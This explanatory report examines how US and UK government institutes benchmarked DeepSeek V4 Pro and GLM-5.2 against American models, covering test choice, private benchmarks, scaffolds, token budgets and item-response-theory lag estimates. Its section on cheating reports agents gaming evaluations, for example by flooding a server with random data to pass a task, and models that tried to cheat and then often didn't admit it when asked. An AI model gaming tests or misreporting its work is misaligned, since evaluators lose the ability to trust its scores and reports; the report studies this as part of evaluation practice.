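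The stronger American models' scores fell by very different amounts, from 81% to 78% for GPT-5.5 and from 87% to 61% for Opus 4.8. Porting a whole tool is a different job from fixing a single problem, and some models may be worse at it. These scores therefore can't show whether, or how much, any developer's model had memorized SWE-Bench Verified.

A better check would compare old, public tasks with new, private tasks of the same kind. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks software through a known flaw, already combines public and private tasks, but the December table gives each model only one score for the whole set. Separate scores would be more informative, although CAISI's analysis of cheating covered only 15 CVE-Bench tasks, too few for a firm conclusion.

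### Two months or eight

The two-month gap comes from DeepSeek's own results, which, as CAISI interprets them, put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The eight-month gap comes from CAISI's tests, which put V4 Pro level with GPT-5. The following table shows which tests account for the difference. Scores are percentages, and a minus sign means V4 Pro was behind.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro against Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro against GPT-5.5 |
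|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | 63 | −17 | 79 | −33 |
| PortBench | 44 | 60 | −16 | 78 | −34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | −14 | 71 | −39 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | −5 | 81 | −7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | −1 | 96 | −6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | +1 | 96 | 0 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | +2 | 79 | −5 |
| SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | +2 | 99 | −3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | +5 | 100 | −3 |

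CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on nine tests. On six of them, V4 Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%, so DeepSeek's claim to have roughly caught up with Opus 4.6 holds on those six. V4 Pro was far behind on the other three, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. Across all nine, V4 Pro averaged 72.1% and Opus 4.6 averaged 76.9%.

These are simple averages, but CAISI gives each subject equal weight when it combines scores. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts for as much as all three mathematics sets together. Including it therefore had a large effect on V4 Pro's overall result. Two months later, CAISI left it out of the GLM-5.2 table.

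The match with GPT-5 is harder to check because GPT-5 isn't in the V4 Pro table. Its December scores are available for four of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro beat it on all four, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 5 on OTIS-AIME 2025, 4 on SMT 2025 and 3 on GPQA-Diamond. These leads are approximate because CAISI may have changed its settings between December and May. But if V4 Pro was better on those four, it must have done worse on other tests for the two models to come out about equal, and CAISI doesn't give GPT-5's scores on those tests.

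The eight-month figure may still be right. A gap can only appear on a test that is hard enough, and most of the six tests on which V4 Pro kept up with Opus 4.6 are close to saturated. The three on which it fell behind cover visual puzzles, programming and hacking, and two separate organizations built them, so a quirk in one test is unlikely to explain all three results. The main exception among the six is FrontierScience, where even the best model in the V4 Pro table missed about a fifth of the questions. That left plenty of room for a gap to appear, but V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 72%. The difference is too small to show that V4 Pro was better at science, but the similar scores suggest it was about as good.

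Someone choosing a model to answer science questions could reasonably rely on DeepSeek's assessment of V4 Pro, but CAISI's assessment is the better guide for running an agent that writes large amounts of code.

### What CAISI's advance commitment covers

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which addresses the suspicion that it picked tests V4 Pro would fail. If it kept to that commitment, it can't have run 20 tests and published only the nine that made DeepSeek look worst. Evaluators can easily select results this way without meaning to, so the commitment is useful.

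CAISI's commitment would be more valuable if outsiders could verify it. CAISI doesn't say when it made the commitment or mention publishing the list of benchmarks in advance. It doesn't state any such commitment in the GLM-5.2 report, which used a different set of tests.

An evaluator can also roughly predict the results before running any tests. In September 2025, CAISI found that the gap between DeepSeek and the best American model was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond test those two subjects. An evaluator that wanted to embarrass DeepSeek could have committed to such tests in advance, fairly confident of the result. But an honest evaluator would probably have chosen them too, because they still separate the leading models and hacking is a central concern for governments.

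The commitment also doesn't cover which results CAISI puts in its charts. In the figure that compares the two sets of results, one panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, on which V4 Pro is roughly level with the leading American models. The other shows only those benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro "lags behind U.S. models". CAISI discloses this in the caption and gives all nine results in a table on the same page. But anyone who sees only the figure is likely to think that V4 Pro does well on DeepSeek's tests and badly on the government's. A panel with all nine benchmarks would have shown V4 Pro ahead of Opus 4.6 on four of them.

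Sometimes an evaluator can't run its usual tests. Because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI based the model's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores drew on several kinds of hacking task. They warn that this makes K3's score less certain. All 41 ExploitBench tasks also involve the same piece of software, so results on another test could look quite different. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, for example, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points on ExploitBench but trailed it by about 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

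Even ExploitBench scores can differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment but 21.4% in the report CAISI had completed about two weeks earlier, and the institutes don't explain why. The 2.6-point difference is about a third of K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2. K3 also beat GLM-5.2 in the simulated network attack, which gives some support to their ranking.

### Whether outsiders can check private tests

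Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. If some of its tasks were faulty, or if its programming languages happened to suit one developer's models, DeepSeek would have no way of finding out. CAISI doesn't say in its 2026 reports how many tools PortBench includes or which languages it uses. In May 2026 it said it planned to publish an in-depth description, but NIST's list of the center's news had no entry for one by December.

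CAISI found such faults when it searched its logs for cheating. Models could pass several tasks in its non-public version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the intended flaw. GPT-4o passed one by sending a server endless random data until it stopped responding, and Opus 4 and o3 also found workarounds for some tasks. The set has 15 tasks, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The public CVE-Bench had loopholes too, and its developers released a corrected version after finding them. CAISI has to find mistakes in its private version itself, without the many people who can check a public benchmark.

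The case for private tests is that public ones lose their value once models can learn the answers. CAISI cites a report by the data company Scale AI that agents had found solutions on websites hosting the benchmarks. Publishing PortBench in full would let DeepSeek check its score but would also let every developer train on the tasks, which would make the next comparison less reliable.

Private tests can also be exposed to outsiders. CAISI describes both PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as uncontaminated, even though outside organizations may have seen some of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI tests the American models through cloud services, so the PortBench tasks pass through other companies' systems, but it runs Chinese models on its own servers. There is no evidence that anyone has trained a model on these tasks, but the risk is greater for the American models.

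Averaging the scores in CAISI's table for the seven public benchmarks gives 79.9% for V4 Pro, 81.3% for Opus 4.6 and 88.9% for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the two private tests shrinks V4 Pro's gap with Opus 4.6 from 4.8 points to 1.4, and its gap with GPT-5.5 from about 14 points to 9. So a reader who distrusts the private tests still has good reason to think that V4 Pro was well behind GPT-5.5, the best American model, but much weaker evidence that it was behind Opus 4.6.

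CAISI could make PortBench easier to trust while keeping most of its current tasks private. It could publish a few sample tasks and the grading software, and release old tasks once it has replaced them. Outside researchers could also run the same models on *RepoMod-Bench* and see whether they rank in a similar order.

The government is also adding new tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a separate NIST program will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data, which raises the same difficulty for outsiders as PortBench. Private companies are building some of the new tests. For example, Scale AI made DualChem to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

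Researchers outside CAISI have also measured the gap between open-weight and closed models, at least for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. UK AISI had used its own tests to put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The two studies measured different models, so neither exactly confirms the other, but both found a gap of months on tests that CAISI didn't choose.

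## How the test runs are made comparable

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same benchmark and report different scores because their test setups differ. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are its instructions to the model, its scaffold and its limit on how much text a model may use.

Chance also affects the results. A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers at Princeton University drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They found that agents often got different results when repeating a task under identical conditions.

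A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how the evaluator counts them. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, its average score on that task is 30%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. An evaluator that allows several attempts, as UK AISI does on its short hacking tasks, needs to say which of these two figures it reports.

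### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

An evaluator can run every model the same way or run each model in the way that suits it best. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union give joint advice on this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They recommend that graders always apply the same criteria to every model. Evaluators may adjust prompts and settings for each model if the aim is to find out what it can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability. They call this adjustment elicitation.

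CAISI gives every model the same scaffold and budget on a given agent benchmark, but follows developers' recommendations for other settings. The table shows its choices for the ability tests in the two 2026 reports.

| Setting | Chinese open-weight models | American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | CAISI's own cloud servers | Cloud services |
| Numerical precision | FP8 for GLM-5.2 | Not stated |
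| Reasoning level | Maximum | "xhigh" for OpenAI's models and "max" for Opus 4.6 in the V4 Pro evaluation |
| Randomness, context length and system prompt | As the developer recommends | Not stated |
| Scaffold for agent tests | ReAct agent | ReAct agent |
| Budget for most agent tests | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens | Same |
| Outer filters | None added | Off |

The reasoning level controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. More reasoning usually raises the score and the cost. Each developer chooses its own labels for these levels, so two models run at "max" may do very different amounts of reasoning.

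### Running the models on different servers

CAISI runs GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its servers and warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. Running the models itself lets CAISI control the version and settings, but also makes it responsible for any installation mistakes.

CAISI ran a lower-precision version of GLM-5.2, called FP8, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. This version needs about half as much memory, but rounding the parameters can make a model slightly worse. Z.ai seems to serve this version to its customers, so the result is a better guide to the product Z.ai sells than to GLM-5.2's best possible performance.

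The International Network warns that faulty software or a wrongly formatted conversation can also make a model perform worse, without an obvious sign in the overall score. It advises evaluators to compare their results with the developer's. CAISI did this for both Chinese models using GPQA-Diamond, and for GLM-5.2 it also used AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems.

If CAISI had installed either model badly, that model's answers would probably have been worse on these tests. But exam questions don't require dozens of steps with tools, so the check could miss a fault that appears only in agent work. Such a fault can change a ranking, as the Japanese institute's first GLM-5.3 result shows. The ranking reversed after a change in how the scaffold handled the model's reasoning. CAISI guards against one cause of such faults by following the developer's advice on preserving a model's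 reasoning. Reproducing a developer's score on an agent benchmark would be a stronger check, though CAISI would have to match the developer's scaffold and budget.

CAISI has less control over the American models. A cloud provider can change how it serves a model, and an outside tester may not notice. The 2026 reports do not mention a similar check of the American developers' published scores.

### How much a prompt can change

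Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests calls for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without this prompt. CAISI doesn't explain why, but a fixed format may make it easier for the grader to find the answer.

GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 on SMT 2025, second among the five models in CAISI's table. A drop of 5% to 10% would put it between about 88 and 93, below all four rivals. The model's mathematical ability would be the same, but a reader would think it was the weakest of the five.

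CAISI doesn't say whether the other models received Z.ai's prompt. It probably reused its May runs for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro, without that prompt, because their mathematics scores in the July report match the May scores after rounding, and Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.2 and its prompt until June. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a better prompt could have added at most 1.3 points to GPT-5.5's score of 98.7 on SMT 2025 and at most 4.3 points to V4 Pro's 95.7.

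Trying many prompts and reporting the best result would be less defensible, because the best prompt might suit only those questions. To prevent this, the International Network suggests tuning the settings on 70% to 80% of a benchmark's questions and keeping the rest for the final score. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so that would leave only six to nine for the final score, too few to compare strong models. CAISI avoided most of the problem by using the developer's prompt, so it didn't have to search for one that raised the score.

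UK AISI says its setup probably slightly underestimates the maximum ability of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to tune them for better performance. An attacker who downloads GLM-5.2 could spend weeks doing that. The delay before attackers have a given hacking ability may therefore be shorter than the four to seven months UK AISI measured. But tuning might improve the closed models too, and UK AISI doesn't say how much tuning they received, so it isn't clear how much the gap would change.

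### Scaffolds and budgets

For most of its agent tests, CAISI uses the ReAct agent from Inspect, a testing toolkit that UK AISI developed. In a ReAct agent, the model repeatedly reasons about what to do and then uses a tool. Every model runs in the same agent software, so none has better tools than its rivals. Some models may still be at a disadvantage if their developers trained them to work with other software.

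The loop could continue for a very long time, so CAISI sets a budget in weighted tokens:

**weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens**

Output is what the model writes. Unique input is the text it reads, not counting repeats. Total input includes the repeats, and it grows quickly because an agent usually receives the whole conversation again at every step. An agent that takes 50 steps and reads an average of 100,000 tokens at each reads 5 million tokens in total, even if only 200,000 of them were new.

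Suppose that this agent also writes 100,000 tokens:

| Type of token | Number | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Unique input | 200,000 | 0.23 | 46,000 |
| Total input | 5,000,000 | 0.02 | 100,000 |
| Sum | | | 246,000 |

CAISI allows 500,000 weighted tokens for each task in SWE-Bench Verified, and the run uses just under half of that. The cap is 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

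The weights roughly follow how developers price tokens. At the prices CAISI lists for GPT-5.4 mini, a new input token costs about 17% as much as an output token, and a reread token costs just under 2% as much. For V4 Pro, the figures are 50% and 0.4%. No single set of weights can match every developer's prices, but counting all tokens equally would make rereading seem far more expensive than it is.

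Equal budgets can disadvantage models that reason at length. If the agent in the example wrote 400,000 tokens instead of 100,000, and read the same amount as before, its total would be 546,000. It would hit the cap before it finished, even if it was close to a solution. CAISI's settings conflict, because it asks for maximum reasoning but counts every output token at full weight.

A cap still makes sense because without one, a slow model could keep trying long after a customer would have given up, and its score would no longer reflect how well it works at a reasonable cost. But two models can use the same number of tokens and cost very different amounts. UK AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. With equal dollar budgets, V4 Pro could use about 70 times as many tokens.

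Testing at several token budgets shows whether the cap affects the result. A higher cap didn't change UK AISI's matches on short hacking tasks, but the budget mattered more in its long simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled, so the two would have looked equally good if UK AISI had stopped them there. With the full 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 only got as far as the older Opus 4.5.

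A low token cap can hide a stronger model's advantage or cut off a slow model. CAISI publishes results at only one token budget per benchmark, so readers can't tell whether V4 Pro would have caught up on PortBench with more tokens or fallen further behind.

For ExploitBench, CAISI instead limits each model to 300 messages per task. This doesn't penalize long reasoning in the same way, but it favors models that get more done in each message.

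### Testing American models without their outer filters

Developers of closed models can protect them by training them to refuse some requests and by adding separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. CAISI's ability tests used versions of the American models without these filters. All the models, including the Chinese ones, kept the refusals their developers had trained into them.

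Testing without filters is a sensible way to measure ability, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure, and a model that could write an attack would look as if it couldn't. But it means the American hacking scores include abilities the public can't fully use. Someone who pays for GPT-5.5 gets the version with filters, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets a model without them. For people who want help with an attack, the gap between the models available to them is probably smaller than the gap in CAISI's table. The filters should matter much less for mathematics or ordinary programming.

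Trained refusals can lower a score too. V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's short hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions without its source code. UK AISI repeated the refused tasks a few times until the model attempted them. Counting each refusal as a failure would have made V4 Pro look less capable than it was. CAISI did not test versions of the open-weight models with the refusals removed, although a determined user could make one.

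### Agents that cheat

An agent can also raise its score by breaking the rules, for instance by looking up the answers or tricking the automatic grader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that in CAISI's old test records, successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the runs on Cybench, the older set of hacking puzzles. The share was about the same on SWE-Bench Verified and at least 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

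A few tenths of a percentage point can't explain the large gaps between models on SWE-Bench Verified. The CVE-Bench figure could change the order of two closely matched models. CAISI no longer lists CVE-Bench in its results tables, but its earlier scores on the benchmark still contribute to the hacking chart in the GLM-5.2 report. The effect on the chart is hard to judge because CAISI doesn't say whether it corrected those scores.

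CAISI reports that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. In more recent UK AISI tests on hacking puzzles, three OpenAI models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all tried to cheat, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The models often didn't admit it when the testers asked. All five are American, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese models cheat more or less than American ones.

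*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access and, in hacking tests, lets agents install software but visit only approved websites. CAISI also rewrote unclear instructions, such as an old CVE-Bench prompt that did not tell models they had to use the specified flaw. When instructions are unclear, a model that interprets them loosely can outscore an equally capable model that interprets them strictly.

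CAISI has several AI models review the records for cheating that gets past these measures, and people check the cases the models flag. During this work, CAISI discovered it had been running SWE-Bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a setting, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading records other evaluators had published.

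### What evaluators should report

In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on running automated benchmarks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) explains that the guidance is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March. NIST's news list showed no final version by early December.

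According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft asks evaluators to document their test settings, estimate the uncertainty in their results and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual tasks, and it describes the release of full test records as an emerging practice. The researchers want it to also require several runs of each task, because two models with the same average score can behave very differently if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

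CAISI's 2026 reports follow much of this advice. They give the scaffold, the budgets, the precision of GLM-5.2 and the uncertainty of most scores. They omit results for individual tasks, the full test records and the number of attempts each model had on SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI may have scored V4 Pro on only about half of the benchmark, judging by the published uncertainties. If a model attempts each of *n* tasks once and solves a share *p* of them, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For GLM-5.2, which scored 75.3% on 489 tasks, this gives 2.0 percentage points, the figure in CAISI's table. The formula also reproduces the figures for the three American models. For V4 Pro it gives 2.0, but CAISI reports 2.8, which would fit about 250 tasks. If CAISI used only some of the tasks, and those were easier or harder than the rest, V4 Pro's score isn't strictly comparable with the others.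 Readers could check this if CAISI published the results for each task.

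## How scores are turned into months behind the frontier

CAISI used test results to calculate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the best American models. It converted the share of tasks each model had solved into a single ability score per model, looked for an American model with about the same score as V4 Pro, and counted the months since that model's release.

### Item response theory

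A plain average of test scores is fair only if every model takes the same tests. CAISI keeps replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones, so a plain average would make newer models look worse than they are. CAISI borrowed item response theory (IRT) from exam marking, where it handles the same problem when students sit different versions of an exam. IRT estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together.

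Suppose model A solves half of an old test and model B solves half of a new one. Their scores alone don't show which is better. But if a third model, C, solves 80% of the old test and 20% of the new one, the new test must be harder, so B must be better than A.

IRT also estimates how much better B is than A. The calculation uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. C's odds are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, a 16-fold difference. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, B has 16 times A's odds of solving any given task, even though the two models never took the same test.

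CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter logistic model. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is:

**p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))**

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and the function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model solves the task. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the model's odds of success by about 2.7. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results.

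For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted the five subjects equally, and the benchmarks equally within each subject. For GLM-5.2, it used 35 models and 15 benchmarks, and fitted hacking separately. CAISI chose the one-parameter model because it was simple and predicted results well.

The one-parameter model has a property that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, calls the sufficiency of sum scores. If two AI models attempt the same tasks, only the number of tasks each solves, not their difficulty, affects its estimated ability. So when AI models have taken all the same tests, CAISI's method ranks them in the same order as a weighted average of their scores would. IRT affects the ranking only when some results are missing, as with GPT-5.4 mini, which has no score on ARC-AGI-2.

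### CAISI's points scale

CAISI reports each model's ability in points, similar to chess Elo ratings. A lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead means 10 times the odds. The table applies this to the four models in the V4 Pro evaluation. The last two columns show each model's expected success on tasks that V4 Pro solves 50% and 90% of the time.

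| Model | Points, with 95% interval | Odds relative to V4 Pro | Where V4 Pro solves 50% | Where V4 Pro solves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 14.1 | 93% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 | 76% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 | 43% | 87% |

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. That gap amounts to 43 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty but only 9 on an easy one. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but the two models' intervals overlap, so CAISI's results don't clearly show which is better.

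The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task. The gap between benchmark scores is smaller because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. On PortBench, for example, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, which is only about 4.5 times the odds. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and V4 Pro solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 61% of the time and average 80%, which is only four times the odds.

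The points have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 800 has meaning only relative to other scores from the same fit. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) adds that IRT estimates depend on which test-takers are in the data. V4 Pro's score can therefore change if CAISI adds or removes other models.

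### From points to months

GPT-5, CAISI's match for V4 Pro, came out in August 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026, so the capability lag is eight months. GPT-5.2, the overall match for GLM-5.2, came out in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2.

The lag isn't proportional to the gap in points because the best American score rose unevenly. If GPT-5's score is about 800, the best score rose by about 460 points between August 2025 and April 2026, an average of 50 to 60 a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only half a month. But about 200 of those 460 points came with Opus 4.6, released in February, and the other 260 came with GPT-5.5 by April. If V4 Pro had scored 200 points higher, it would have matched Opus 4.6, and its lag would have fallen from eight months to two.

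Matching also requires a rival with a similar score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by scaling01 (2026), explains that without one, an evaluator can pick the nearest American model below the Chinese one, which overstates the lag, or the nearest one above, which understates it. The third option, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the time between the lines. This smooths out irregular release dates, but it can also hide a real change in the pace of progress.

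CAISI's charts include a line for each country, fitted to the models that set a new national high when they were released. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI concluded from its chart that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months, the same gap that matching V4 Pro with GPT-5 gives.

The GLM-5.2 report starts its lines with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning at that point. On Epoch AI's ability index, the frontier rose 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, so a single line through both periods would fit neither well.

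The shaded areas around CAISI's lines are 95% Working–Hotelling bands. They show which straight lines are compatible with the data, and CAISI rejects any line that leaves the band at any point. Because the band has to hold for all dates at once, it is wider than a margin of error for one date. With eight models, it extends 3.2 standard errors on each side of the line, compared with 2.4 for a single date. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by tomwong001, lists roughly that many Chinese frontier models from what appears to be CAISI's May chart.

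The bands show how uncertain the line is, assuming progress is linear. Some evidence supports that assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, reports that estimated ability rose linearly over time, even though the estimates didn't use dates. But a straight line fitted to a handful of models can't show whether the latest release is the start of a faster trend.

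### UK AISI's method

UK AISI matches models directly by success rate, without a common scale. It rates 18 of its 70 short hacking tasks as suitable for people with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, which is more convincing than equal averages would be. The expert-level result is less precise, though, because each task accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score.

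The institute also runs each model ten times through its simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and covers about 20 computers. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows the lags from these tests beside those from CAISI's.

| Tested model | Test | Closest rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
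| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Both models were further behind on the network attack than on the short tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this as a sign that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than closed ones (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). UK AISI is more cautious and treats the network results as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

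UK AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The older figure comes from internal tests, and UK AISI hasn't published the results for each model. The gap in hacking ability has probably narrowed, but the newer figure is based on two models, which are too few to establish a trend.

UK AISI's tests measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open-weight models have now, which scaling01 calls the backward-looking gap. UK AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare, but strictly, that time is the forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models. The two gaps are equal only if both groups of models improve at the same steady rate.

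GLM-5.2 would be four months behind Opus 4.6 on the short tasks however good Mythos Preview turned out to be, so that figure doesn't reflect a sudden jump by the leaders. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In July, scaling01 used trend lines to estimate a backward-looking gap of about six months for Chinese models in general ability, and a forward-looking gap of about 11 months to the level of Mythos Preview. The second estimate is much less certain because it depends on a forecast and on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

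### Whether one number can describe a model

CAISI's formula assumes that a single ability determines how well a model does at everything from mathematics to hacking. If that were true, the more able of two models would be more likely to succeed at every task, and would lose a benchmark only by chance. But in the GLM-5.2 report's software engineering tests, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and lost to it by 17 points on PortBench. Given CAISI's margins of error, chance is unlikely to explain either result.

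The single score is still useful as a kind of average, but the lag can differ by subject. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking, so it was probably more than six months behind in some other subject.

The assumption also fits some benchmarks badly. GPT-5.5 scored only 7 points higher than V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 points higher on FrontierScience. If its odds of solving each task were 14 times V4 Pro's, the gaps should have been much larger, unless almost every task was very easy or practically impossible for both models. Faulty questions could have that effect, because no model can reliably solve a task with a wrong answer key. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%, but the review's nine did not include SWE-Bench Verified or FrontierScience.

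Epoch AI handles such differences by estimating a slope as well as a difficulty for each benchmark. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability more sharply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. CAISI's formula has no slope, but it estimates the difficulty of each task separately, and a wide spread of difficulties within a benchmark has an effect similar to that of a shallow slope.

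IRT also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this can be a problem for AI benchmarks. ExploitBench probably violates the assumption, since all its tasks involve the same software and the achievements within each task build on one another. Treating related results as independent makes the margin of error too small. ExploitBench and PortBench also give partial credit, but CAISI's published formula covers only success and failure, and CAISI doesn't explain how it fits partial scores into it.

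### Weights and missing results

The subject weights affect the gap. Averaging the scores within each of the five subjects and then across them gives 63.1% for V4 Pro and 70.7% for Opus 4.6, a difference of 7.7 points. Without ARC-AGI-2, the difference falls to 5.3 points. The weights reflect a judgment about which subjects matter, and CAISI doesn't explain why it made them equal. Its GLM-5.2 report doesn't mention subject weights.

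Equal weights don't give the subjects equal influence on the ability score either. A task that a model solves about half the time provides much more information about its ability than one it nearly always solves. In the one-parameter model, this information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.03 at 97%. The saturated mathematics sets therefore do little to separate the leading models, and the harder tests largely determine their order.

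CAISI used IRT to estimate how V4 Pro would have done on the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles it hadn't attempted. This is better than scoring V4 Pro only on the puzzles it attempted, which might have been unusually easy or hard. But it assumes that V4 Pro would do as well on the remaining puzzles as IRT predicts, so the estimate would miss any unusual weakness on those puzzles.

GPT-5.4 mini's missing ARC-AGI-2 result raises the same problem. Its overall score depends on the assumption that it is about as good at visual puzzles as at everything else. Its margin of error is 46 points, compared with 27 or 28 for the other three models, possibly because of the missing test.

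The small number of test-takers is another concern. AI evaluations test few models on many tasks, unlike a typical school exam, which has many students and few questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examine how this affects IRT in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), they found that estimates of the tasks' properties were poor with 30 test-takers, and CAISI has 35. They recommend generating artificial results from the fitted IRT model and checking whether the method recovers the values that produced them. CAISI doesn't report such a check.

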